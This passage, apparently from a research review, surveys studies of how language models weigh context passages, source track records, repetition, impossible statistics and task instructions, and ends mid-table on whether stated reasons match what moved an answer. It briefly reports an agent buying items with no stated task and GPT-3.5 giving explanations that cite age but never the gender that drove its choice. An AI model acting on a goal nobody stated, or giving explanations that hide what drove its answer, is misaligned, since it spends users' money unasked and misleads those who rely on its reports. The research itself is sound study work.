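Suppose the bridge is famous, and the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.94 without either article. ContextCite's weight for each article falls from 2.94 to about 0.10. An unrelated article would also get a weight near zero, so a low weight could mean that the article is irrelevant or that the model had already learned the information in it during training.

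Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this by controlling what a model had learned. They trained a copy of each of three models on a set of cybersecurity documents. The training raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions, asked without any passages, from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B. For each of 1,987 questions, they assembled six passages, three from the training documents and three from documents not used in this training.

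They compared how ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods ranked the passages before and after training. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and agreement on the top positions counts most. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so the lowest scores were barely better than chance.

Next, Trinh and colleagues used the scores to guess which passages came from the training documents, mostly by treating a low score as a sign that the model already knew the content. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They explain that deleting a passage from the prompt doesn't delete what the model has learned, so these methods can't separate what the model took from the prompt from what it learned in training.

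The test was especially hard because it used only questions that the trained copy could answer correctly without any passages. Deleting a relevant passage that the model had never seen might therefore have as little effect as deleting a familiar one, so the unseen passage could easily get a low score and count as known.

Whether the change in rankings is a failure depends on what the scores are for. Trinh and colleagues want a passage that helps answer the question to keep its score even if the model has already learned the same information. That suits someone choosing which evidence to show a reader. But if an engineer wants to know what a passage added for a particular model, a score near zero is correct when the model would have given the same answer without it. This also limits AttriBoT's use of small models as stand-ins, since a small model may need a passage that the large one doesn't.

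Asking the model where its answer came from has a different weakness, because the model may not have stored an accurate record of the source. While a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) altered these results after four models had answered a question, then asked the models whether the answer came from the document or their own knowledge. Changing or removing the results stored for the document never changed the reply. But when the researchers swapped in the results stored for the question and answer from another run with identical wording, the reply matched that other run in every eligible case. The models evidently relied on what they had stored while answering and did not check the document again.

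A simple first check is to run the model without any passages. If the original answer becomes unlikely, it depended on something in the passages. If the answer stays likely, the model didn't need them, but it may still have used them when it had them. To test that, a researcher can change 1932 to 1935 in both articles and see whether the answer changes, although the edited articles then conflict with what the model learned in training.

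## Which evidence does a language model weigh when sources conflict?

Suppose one article says a bridge opened in 1932 and another says 1935. Deleting an article would show how much it affected the model's answer, but not why the model relied on it. The article may have come from a better source, described a later event, quoted precise figures or appeared last in the prompt. Each of these is a cue, a feature of evidence that could affect a judgement. Cue influence is how much the model's choice changes when one cue changes and the rest stay fixed.

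Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. In the mid-twentieth century, Egon Brunswik described judgement as inference from several imperfect cues, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease from symptoms that are not decisive on their own. Kenneth Hammond and others developed this into judgement analysis. They gave a person many cases, recorded each judgement and used regression to estimate how much weight the person gave each cue.

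Market researchers use a closely related method called conjoint analysis, in which people choose between products that differ in several ways, such as price and size. The method came from mathematical psychology, according to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026). *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) reports that Green and Rao brought it to marketing and that Green and Srinivasan made it a standard method there.

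### Estimating the weight of each cue

A single choice can't show how much weight each factor had. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she wanted small classes, but she would have made the same choice if she had picked the name that comes first in the alphabet.

Researchers can separate the effects of different cues by varying them independently over many cases. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes a typical conjoint experiment, in which the researcher randomises all the attributes of each option together, using probabilities fixed in advance. With a few yes-or-no cues, a researcher can instead test every combination, which is called a factorial design and takes eight cases for three cues. Each cue then appears equally often with every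 setting of the others, so its average effect can't be due to another cue that happened to accompany it.

The usual model for such choices is logistic. For two conflicting claims, A and B:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

s = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + p

Here d₁ is 1 if the first cue favours A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it favours neither, and w₁ is that cue's weight. The last term, p, is the effect of position. When A comes first, p is positive if the model tends to pick the first claim, and its sign flips when A comes second. The total, s, is the log-odds of choosing A.

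Suppose a model gives a weight of 1.5 to a better track record, 1.0 to a more recent date and 0.5 to coming first. Claim A has the better track record and claim B is more recent. If A comes first, s is 1.5 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the model chooses A 73% of the time. If A comes second, s is 0, and the model chooses A 50% of the time. The average of the two values of s is 0.5, which is the combined effect of track record and date with the effect of position removed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses an equivalent correction to estimate how 12 models weigh risk against return when they choose investments.

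### Recognising a cue and acting on it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios, with 48 separate requests per scenario. In one scenario, a binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet, and two observers disagree about which. One observer's earlier reports proved correct in 7 of 8 cases, and the other's in 4 of 8. The team then swapped the two track records and left everything else alone:

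cue influence = P(lower | its source has the better record) − P(lower | its source has the worse record)

They also asked each model which observer had the better record. They put this question in a separate conversation, so the model couldn't see its answer when it chose a cabinet.

The table shows results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. All columns except the first are changes in percentage points. "Separate observations" compares reports that come from different original observations with reports that share one. "Event time" compares a report of an event that happened after an earlier trusted record with a report of an event that happened before it. A negative figure for text order means the model favoured whatever came later in the prompt.

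| Model | Recognised better record (%) | Track records swapped | Separate observations | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
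| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

All seven models could tell which observer had the better record, but swapping the records had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices and reversed all of GPT-6 Sol's. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better observer in both versions, the effect of the swap was still 0.7 points, so occasional failures to recognise the better observer don't explain the small effects.

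Recognising which observer has the better record is a fairly easy test, though. In a follow-up, Qwen3.5-27B gave both observers' exact scores only 54.5% of the time. When the two records were equal, it never identified them as equal.

Zhang and colleagues don't treat either cabinet as the correct answer. But if nothing else favours one cabinet, and the observers really are right 7/8 and 4/8 of the time, the odds are 7 to 1 that the better observer is right when they disagree. A model that always made its best guess would then switch every time, an effect of 100 points. One that chose each answer in proportion to that answer's chance of being right would show an effect of 75 points. Eight past cases are a small sample, and the scenarios contain other evidence, so a smaller effect could be reasonable, though an effect of zero is harder to justify.

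Even so, a result of zero doesn't prove that the track record had no weight inside the model. In the logistic model, raising s by 2 raises the probability by 46 percentage points if s starts at −1, but by only 4 if it starts at 3. The Qwen models also always gave their most probable answer, so a swap that lowered that answer's probability from 95% to 60% would not have changed their choice. The Qwen models answered without reasoning first, while the models accessed through companies' interfaces ran on their providers' settings, so some of the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol may come from how the models were run.

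Another set of scenarios tested whether models count the same evidence twice. The team first had one messenger repeat a report, then had a second messenger pass on the same report, and finally gave the second messenger an independent observation. Only the last step added new evidence. For GPT-5.4, the three steps moved choices by 2.7, 1.3 and 75.0 points, which is close to ideal. For Claude Opus 4.7, they moved choices by 17.3, 9.7 and 27.0 points, so repeating the report had more than half the effect of a new observation.

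An ordinary accuracy test would have missed nearly all of this, because all seven models in the table were right at least 96% of the time when the team added a trusted record that settled where the binder was.

### Telling a model how to weigh evidence

Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models weigh evidence by adding text just before the question. The table shows the effect of swapping the track records, in percentage points, across all 500 scenarios.

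| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts plus a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Under the rule, which didn't favour either answer, the model was supposed to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened. It was not supposed to count repeats of one observation as independent support or to decide by text order alone.

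In the two larger models, restating the facts made track records matter, and the rule made them matter much more. The smallest model still ignored track records, but the rule raised its response to independent observations from 36.2 to 58.2 points. So the larger models' low figures in the original test can change with the prompt. The effect of text order changed too, falling from 41.8 to 16.0 points on Qwen3.5-27B when irrelevant text was added.

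However, the rule names the cue that the test measures, so a model that simply obeyed instructions would also show a large increase. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to tell better judgement from compliance. Researchers would give a model both genuine updates and plausible false ones, vary dates, origins and instructions separately, and count both justified and unjustified switches. Zhang and colleagues checked that accuracy stayed at 100% when a trusted record gave the answer, but those cases were too easy to show whether the model had become too willing to follow a source with a good record.

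### Statistics that can't be right

A track record is stated openly, but other cues take work to check. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They varied how one source presented its estimate and measured how far the model's answer moved towards it:

source-reliance index = (answer − consensus) / (source − consensus)

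The consensus is the average of the other sources' estimates. If the consensus is 100, the source's estimate is 140 and the model's answer is 130, the index is (130 − 100)/(140 − 100) = 0.75. The index is 0 if the model's answer matches the consensus and 1 if it matches the source's estimate. Pradhan and Goley adapted the index from "weight of advice", which psychologists use to measure how far people move towards an adviser's estimate.

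The index becomes unstable when the gap between the source and the consensus is small. Adding 2 to the model's answer raises the index by 0.05 if the gap is 40, but by 0.4 if the gap is 5. Pradhan and Goley therefore compare only cases with the same level of agreement among the sources.

In one version of the chat, the source described a sound method and gave valid statistics. In another, it described the same method but gave impossible statistics. For example, it reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400 customers. With a retention rate of 75%, a sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 points wide.

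When the source disagreed with all the others, adding impossible statistics to the description of the method increased models' reliance on it about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Yet when the researchers showed models only the retention claim and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources.

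Their results by topic are more mixed. An appendix reports each source's share of the total influence on the answer, where 25% would be equal weighting. On customer retention, the source's share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 66% with valid statistics, 44% with impossible ones and 44% with none. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 showed nearly the same pattern, so the impossible interval added little or no influence in these three models. On advertising, the impossible statistics did add influence, but the models rarely detected the flaw even when shown the claim alone, so they had little ability to detect it that they could have neglected to use.

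The best support for the conclusion comes from public health, where the source reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, higher than the measurements could support. Claude Opus 4.5 caught this 96% of the time when it reviewed the claim alone, but in the chat the source's share was 84% with the impossible correlation and 75% with a valid one. The instructions also differed, with the first setting asking for a statistical review and the chat asking for an estimate. When asked for a review, models criticised every claim, including the valid ones.

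Pradhan and Goley also gave models a list of the exact statistical checks to make. The table shows the source-reliance index when the source alone disagreed with the others.

| Model | Valid | Impossible | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
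| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The paper describes the result as blanket scepticism, because the three models that clearly relied less on impossible statistics when given the checklist (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4) also relied less on valid ones. But the gap between reliance on valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. For GPT-5.4, reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.22 and reliance on valid ones by only 0.04. The checklist seems to have helped models tell valid statistics from impossible ones, though imperfectly, and few users would know in advance which checks to list.

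### Official sources and repeated claims

Models also respond to who is speaking when they have no track record to go on. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. They first recorded the probability of each answer with no sources named, then attributed the tables to invented sources:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

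If naming the sources raises the probability of answer A from 60% to 75%, the model's preference for A's source is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the original 60% removes any preference for the answer itself. The team also ran every case in both orders to control for position.

Government agencies ranked first overall and newspapers second, ahead of named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The same ranking appeared in 11 models when they could also reply that the question couldn't be answered.

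Repetition reversed the models' preference for government sources over social media. Schuster and colleagues showed the models a government table once and a conflicting social media table twice. All 13 models then favoured the social media table, even when both copies came from the same user. The second copy shifted the preference by an average of 30 points when it came from the same user and 34 when it came from a different one. A single table that named two users as its sources shifted it by only 6 points. So the models responded mostly to seeing the text twice, and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

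Repetition had much less effect on most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and in GPT-6 Sol it counted against the repeated claim by 23 points. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Zhang and colleagues tested mostly newer models and repeated a short message within a longer story instead of duplicating a table.

Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition in one small model, Gemma 3 4B, by training it to give the same answer probabilities with and without the extra copy. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect by 78% when government and social media sources conflicted. Asking a model which source it finds more credible is a poor substitute for such experiments, because the model's stated preference was significantly opposed to its behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

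### What an average weight can hide

Each of these weights is an average over cases that somebody designed, and it can hide how cues work together. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger amount later. The size of the later amount didn't affect its choices, but the amounts did matter when both arrived at the same time. The first result alone would suggest that amount had no weight. GPT-3.5 apparently compared the delays first and used the amounts only if the delays were equal.

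Some effects in the evidence experiments also depended on other factors. Independent observations moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 55 points on average, but much less when both sources had good records. If the reported interaction is the difference between the two effects, the effect was about 36 points with good records and 74 with poor ones. GPT-5.4's text-order effect averaged −13.8 points, but it was −1.7 for earlier events and −26.0 for later ones. Such interactions aren't universal. When Zhang and colleagues added them to a statistical model of the Qwen models' choices, its predictions hardly improved.

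A second difficulty is that the size of a weight depends on how consistently the model chooses. A model with weights of 3 for track record and 1.5 for recency has the same priorities as one with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, but the second model's choices look much more random. In the investment choices, Buchanan and Foster found that the scale of Gemma 4's preferences was nearly 40 times that of Llama 3.1 8B, while the two models' estimated aversion to risk differed by only about a factor of two. Comparisons between models should therefore use the ratios of weights, unless the question is how strongly each model responds.

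Mistakes can look like weak preferences too. Suppose a model always follows the better source, except that on 20% of cases it picks at random. It will choose the better source 90% of the time, and so will a model that never picks at random but gives track records a weight of about 2.2. One pair of track records isn't enough to tell the two models apart, but doubling the strength of the evidence would leave the first at 90% and raise the second to about 99%. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates random lapses, inconsistency and a tendency to repeat the last action alongside the preferences. It still has to fix the overall scale of the weights, because scale and consistency can't be estimated separately from the choices.

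Position effects are strongest when the options are otherwise equal. When Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical investments, several almost always picked the same label. Presenting every case in both orders removes a constant position effect from the estimate, but users see only one order, so a close decision may still depend on which option comes first. Adding a third investment, worse than both, also changed the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other. So a weight estimated from two conflicting articles may not apply when a search returns ten.

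Weights can change even more between kinds of task. Abels and colleagues gave three models standard choice tests, in which the models valued a partner's payoff about as much as their own. In games where the two players' interests could conflict, the same models gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. Estimates from one game still helped to predict choices in another. These choices were about money and the environment, so the size of the shift may not carry over to factual questions, but there too, weights estimated on one kind of task may not hold on another.

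Brunswik wanted researchers to study judgement in cases like those people actually meet, where cues are often correlated. A factorial design varies the cues independently to separate their effects, but this also produces rare combinations, such as a reliable observer with a blurred photograph. A company that wants to know how its model treats conflicting documents could start with real ones, change one cue at a time, and keep only the versions that could plausibly occur. It would get fewer clean comparisons, but the cases would be closer to those its users will bring.

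## How does the task change what a model attends to?

The Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus recorded a viewer's eye movements over the same painting under seven different instructions, and published the results in a 1965 book. The painting, by Ilya Repin, shows a man returning unexpectedly from exile to his family. *Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference* describes two of the results. The viewer looked at furniture and clothing when asked about the family's material circumstances, and at faces when asked about people's ages.

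Yarbus made these recordings with only one participant. *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* (Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka, 2026) repeated the experiment with 144. Viewers hardly looked at the furniture when estimating ages, memorising clothes or judging how long the man had been away. They looked mainly at the man when judging how long he had been away, and mainly at the children when asked what the family had been doing before he arrived. A statistical model could identify the task from gaze alone more often than chance. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so familiarity with the picture may explain some of the differences, but it wouldn't explain why people looked at the man when the question was about him.

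Fačevicová and colleagues compared shares of viewing time because people work at different speeds. One viewer looked at the visitor for 8.3 seconds and another for 2.2, but these were 46% and 48% of their total viewing times. The drawback is that when one share rises, the others have to fall, as with attention weights in a language model.

A model's task context is the instruction, question or goal that applies when it processes an input. If task context affects models as it affects people, an attribution measured under one question may be wrong for another.

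### Does model attention follow the task as gaze does?

*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared attention in early transformers with the eye movements of 12 people. It used recordings of people reading 48 sentences normally and of people searching those sentences for relationships between the things mentioned. The table shows how closely the time people spent on each word correlated with several measures of that word's importance. Attention flow traces attention through all the layers of a model, and the E-Z Reader is an older, rule-based model of human reading.

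| Measure | Normal reading | Reading for the task |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| BERT trained on the task, attention flow | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| BERT trained on the task, average attention in last layer | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The two human readings had a correlation of 0.72, so the task did change how people read. The trained version of BERT matched the task reading no better than the untrained one, which suggests that training didn't change its attention in the same way. Average attention in the last layer did move towards the task reading, though its correlation with gaze was weak throughout.

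The task may still have influenced the trained model, since attention is a doubtful guide to what affects its output. Brandl and colleagues also fed words to the trained BERT one at a time, starting with those that each measure ranked highest. On the relationship task, the order from task-specific human gaze led to the right answer more effectively than the order from any transformer's attention flow, including BERT's own.

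### Changing the task to test an attribution method

Changing the task can also test attribution methods. Yona and Greenfeld trained one network to name a digit and another to name the shape beside it. The test requires knowing only which network relies more on the same pixels, not the correct attribution scores.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a test by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 100,000 pictures, pairing each of ten objects with each of ten scenes. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

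They then checked that the two networks used different parts of the picture. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing would give, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8%, while the object network's did not drop.

Their first measure is the contrast between the two networks:

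contrast = average score of object pixels in the object network − average score of the same pixels in the scene network

TCAV had the highest contrast, with GradCAM close behind. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as "dog", matters to a network, instead of scoring pixels. A finer version of the test used ten scene networks. A dog appeared in every training picture of one scene for the first network and of every scene for the tenth, so it went from a strong clue to a useless one. Only TCAV and GradCAM closely tracked this decline in importance. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible in its maps throughout. It had done better in Yona and Greenfeld's test, so its result depends on the kind of picture.

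The second measure used only the scene network and compared each pasted object's score with that of the piece of scene it covered. The object should score lower, because pasting it over the scene made the network slightly less accurate. GradCAM and the plain gradient did best. For the third measure, Yang and Kim added a dog-like patch that they had adjusted until it left the network's output almost unchanged. Most methods other than GradCAM and the plain gradient scored the area much higher with the patch than without it in over 80% of cases.

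The third result is the weakest evidence against those methods. A patch can leave the output unchanged either because the network ignores it or because it adds as much evidence as it hides. In the second case, a higher score could be correct. The contrast between networks avoids this problem because removing the objects showed which network relied on them. GradCAM was the only pixel-scoring method that did well on all three measures, while the plain gradient had low contrast. But the test checks only the direction of a difference, so a method can pass it and still get the size of every score wrong.

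### The same facts under two instructions

Yang and Kim needed two networks, but a user can switch a language model's task by changing one sentence of the prompt. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) uses this to study how the task affects a model's internal workings. Each prompt specifies which of three one-way connections are present: A to B, B to C and A to C. Depending on the instruction, the model must determine either whether the path from A through B to C is complete or whether A connects directly to C.

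Suppose the first two connections are present and the third is absent. The answer to the path question is yes, and removing either of the first two connections would change it. The answer to the direct question is no, and only adding the third would change it. A correct attribution for one question would therefore be wrong for the other, even though the facts are the same.

To see what changes inside the model, Mohapatra and Bassett chose three attention heads at increasing depths and one later point in the network. They shifted a head's output slightly in each direction and measured the response further on:

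influence = (response to a shift of +2 − response to a shift of −2) / 4

One unit is the standard deviation of that head's output along the chosen direction. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the smallest of the five models, changing the instruction from the path question to the direct one raised the first head's influence on the third from 0.0107 to 0.0238 and lowered the first head's influence on the later point from 0.0446 to 0.0346. The instruction therefore changed the relative strength of the head's effects, not just their overall strength.

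The size of the change varied a lot between models. Mohapatra and Bassett treated each model's influence values on each task as a vector and measured the angle between the two vectors. For the three heads alone, the angle was 30.9° in Qwen3-14B but only 0.48° in Gemma-2-9B, where the pattern was nearly the same for both tasks.

They also altered the internal activations that represented one fact, as if the prompt had said "present" instead of "absent" or the reverse. The edit had a much larger effect on the answer when the question depended on that fact. After subtracting the effect of scrambled edits of the same size, the effect was larger for relevant questions than for irrelevant ones by 13 to 17 on the log-odds scale in Gemma and by 36 to 52 in Qwen.

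### Switching the task without changing the prompt

In one experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett changed the task without changing the written instruction. They numbered the facts and asked either "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" or the same question about Fact 2. The experiment then had three steps.

1. Average the model's activations under each question, using prompts in which the two facts are both present or both absent. The two questions then have the same answer, so the difference between the averages should represent the task and not the answer.
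2. Give the model a new prompt that asks about Fact 1, and add this difference to its activations at an early layer.
3. Record the answer, and measure how strongly later attention heads respond when each fact changes.

In both Gemma and Qwen, the edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers. On the other 512, where the answers were the same, both models stayed correct. Two random edits of matching size changed none of the 1,024 answers, so disturbing the model at that layer wasn't enough to cause the switch.

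The later heads also began responding to the other fact. In one late head in Gemma, the average squared response to a change in Fact 1 fell from 16.4 to 0.14, while the response to a change in Fact 2 rose from 0.21 to 16.7, even though the prompt still asked about Fact 1. What this head responds to therefore depends on the task, so a measurement from one task may not hold for another.

However, these heads were not the main cause of the new answer. When Mohapatra and Bassett restored either of two selected heads to its original output, they recovered only 0.6% to 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer. Many other components must also have contributed to the change.

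They also tested whether knowing the current task helps predict a head's effects. They used small test shifts in one head to estimate how a later head would respond, once with the task edit and once without it. They then changed a fact and used these estimates to predict the later head's response. In Gemma, the estimate from the matching task condition had a squared error 53.6% lower than the average of the two estimates, but in Qwen it was only 5.0% lower. The matching estimate in Qwen was also only 19% better than predicting no response. Task context clearly matters in both models, but this simple way of using it worked well only in Gemma.

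### When an agent neglects its task

The models in those experiments nearly always answered the question they were given. Agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal, can instead respond to the situation and neglect the task. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took 400 moments from simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They replaced the task with "xxxx", left everything else unchanged, and told the agents they could ask for clarification.

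GPT-5.6-Sol still took an action in 81.3% of its responses on household chores, 36.7% on science experiments and 94.6% on shopping. It was more likely to act when the situation suggested a next step, such as opening a closed safe after carrying a phone to it. On household chores, it acted 99.7% of the time then, compared with 28.9% when the next step was unclear. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote that nobody had stated the user's goal and that its own earlier choice of grey curtains must have been intentional, then bought them.

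Acting without a stated task can be reasonable, because the earlier actions came from an agent that knew the task and are therefore evidence about it. A choice of grey, for example, suggests that the user asked for grey. Asking before spending the user's money would have been safer, but the "xxxx" test can't show whether an agent would ignore a clear instruction.

Liu and colleagues therefore also studied how agents' attention changes during training. They trained seven open models to imitate recorded actions, with the full task in every prompt, and measured attention on a fixed set of prompts and responses. As training went on, average attention to the words of the task generally fell, and attention to the current situation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, most attention heads attended less to the task at the end of training than at the start.

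These two trends are not independent evidence, because attention weights add up to 1. The average also counts every head equally, whether or not that head affects the action. As Liu and colleagues point out, words after the task description can carry information about the task, so a model can use the task without attending directly to its description. The fall in attention is a reason to suspect that the task has lost influence, but testing this requires changing the task.

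They did this by giving the agent a new task for which the recorded action was wrong, such as a task that asks for red when the recorded action selects blue. The table shows how often four of the models still repeated the recorded action, as a percentage of all responses, before and after training.

| Model | Household chores | Science experiments | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 → 21.1 | 0.5 → 10.2 | 10.0 → 8.6 |
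| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |

Across all seven models, the figure rose in 20 of 21 cases. These are real mistakes, and Liu and colleagues conclude that training made the models less sensitive to the task. But that doesn't follow from these figures alone, because training on recorded actions should also make those actions more common when they are right. The influence of the task on an action is a difference:

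task influence = P(recorded action | original task) − P(recorded action | new task)

Suppose training raises the first probability from 10% to 80% and the second from 1% to 14%. The agent makes the mistake 14 times as often, but the task's influence on the action, which is the difference between the two probabilities, rises from 9 to 66 percentage points. A separate result suggests that the task still had considerable influence, at least in shopping. After training on all three environments together, Qwen3-8B repeated the old action in 11.4% of its shopping responses but took an action known to suit the new task in 77.8%.

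Liu and colleagues also changed the training itself. Their method compares how well a model predicts the recorded response under the original task and under a similar but different task:

ratio = prediction error under the different task / prediction error under the original task

The method adds a penalty if this ratio falls below its value at the start of training. With this method, Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task was 47.6%, compared with 42.5% with ordinary training, and the model repeated unsuitable actions less often. Choosing the different task at random gave success rates close to those of ordinary training. This may be because an unrelated task already makes the recorded response unlikely, so the model has little to learn from the comparison.

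### Telling a model which features to use

An instruction can also specify which evidence to use without changing the task, like the rule that made some models give more weight to track records. In *FiLoRA*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow such instructions. In one experiment, a model identifies a film's genre from its plot and poster, and might be instructed to focus on the story and ignore the poster's appearance.

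They left the original model's weights W unchanged and added a small trainable update for each kind of evidence, such as story content or visual appearance. The instruction sets a gate between 0 and 1 for each update:

adjusted weights = W + g₁ × update₁ + g₂ × update₂ + …

They then measured how much the model's prediction changed when they slightly changed each gate. "Core" evidence, such as the plot, should decide the answer, while "shortcut" evidence, such as the poster's colours, only tends to occur alongside that answer.

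| Instruction | Sensitivity to core gates | Sensitivity to shortcut gates |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on core evidence | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| Neutral | 0.112 | 0.098 |
| Ignore core evidence | 0.069 | 0.153 |

The pattern matches the instructions, but each gate controls an update to the model rather than a part of the input, so a model could be sensitive to the "appearance" gate without relying more on the poster. Part of the result also comes from how Chung and colleagues trained the model. When the instruction favoured shortcuts, they trained it towards a different label based on the shortcut evidence, and an optional penalty pushed the gates in the direction the instruction called for.

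The FiLoRA paper's tests on the inputs are more informative. Removing shortcut features changed the FiLoRA model's predictions less than those of models with ordinary training or with instructions alone. To test control over a single feature, one could keep the plot fixed, swap the poster, and see whether the prediction changes less when the model is instructed to ignore appearance.

### Would the weights hold for another task?

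An attribution or cue weight measured on one task may not hold for another, so applying it to a new task is a prediction that needs its own test. Mohapatra and Bassett's estimates haven't had such a test, because every prompt needed fresh measurements. They suggest trying the estimates on new facts and instructions without remeasuring.

Suppose a company has estimated how its model weighs two cues when articles disagree about the year a bridge opened. The weights are 1.5 for a better track record and 1.0 for a more recent date. The company now wants the model to summarize such articles, and needs to know whether the weights still apply.

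To test whether the old weights transfer to a new task, researchers would keep the same pairs of articles and change only the instruction. Before looking at any summaries, they would use the old weights to predict how often the summary gives each article's year, and how that changes when the track records or dates are swapped. They would then compare these predictions with the results and with two other sets of predictions, one assuming that the cues have no effect and one using weights estimated from a separate set of summaries. If the old weights predict the results nearly as well as the new ones, they transfer.

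The size of the weights also reflects how consistently the model chooses, so their ratio may transfer to a new task even if their size doesn't. If both weights halved, one scaling factor would correct the old predictions. If the new weights were 0.3 for track record and 1.2 for recency, recency would now matter more than track record, and no scaling factor could correct the old predictions.

The company would also need several wordings of each instruction. If the weights change as much between two wordings of the same question as between answering and summarising, the difference between those tasks may come from the wording. Finally, the test should include tasks that call for different evidence, because weights that carry over from "When did the bridge open?" to "In what year did it open?" may not carry over to a question about which article is out of date.

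## Do a model's stated reasons match what moved its answer?

Estimating how a model weighs evidence takes many controlled comparisons, so most people ask the model why it gave its answer. A stated reason is a factor named in the reasoning the model writes before answering (its chain of thought) or in an explanation it writes afterwards. The basic check is to change a single factor and see whether the answer changes and whether the model's stated reasons include that factor.

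In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to score many such tests together. Each edit gets two yes-or-no labels, one for whether it changed the answer and one for whether the explanation named it, and the score is the correlation between them. Suppose 100 edits gave these results:

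| | Named | Not named |
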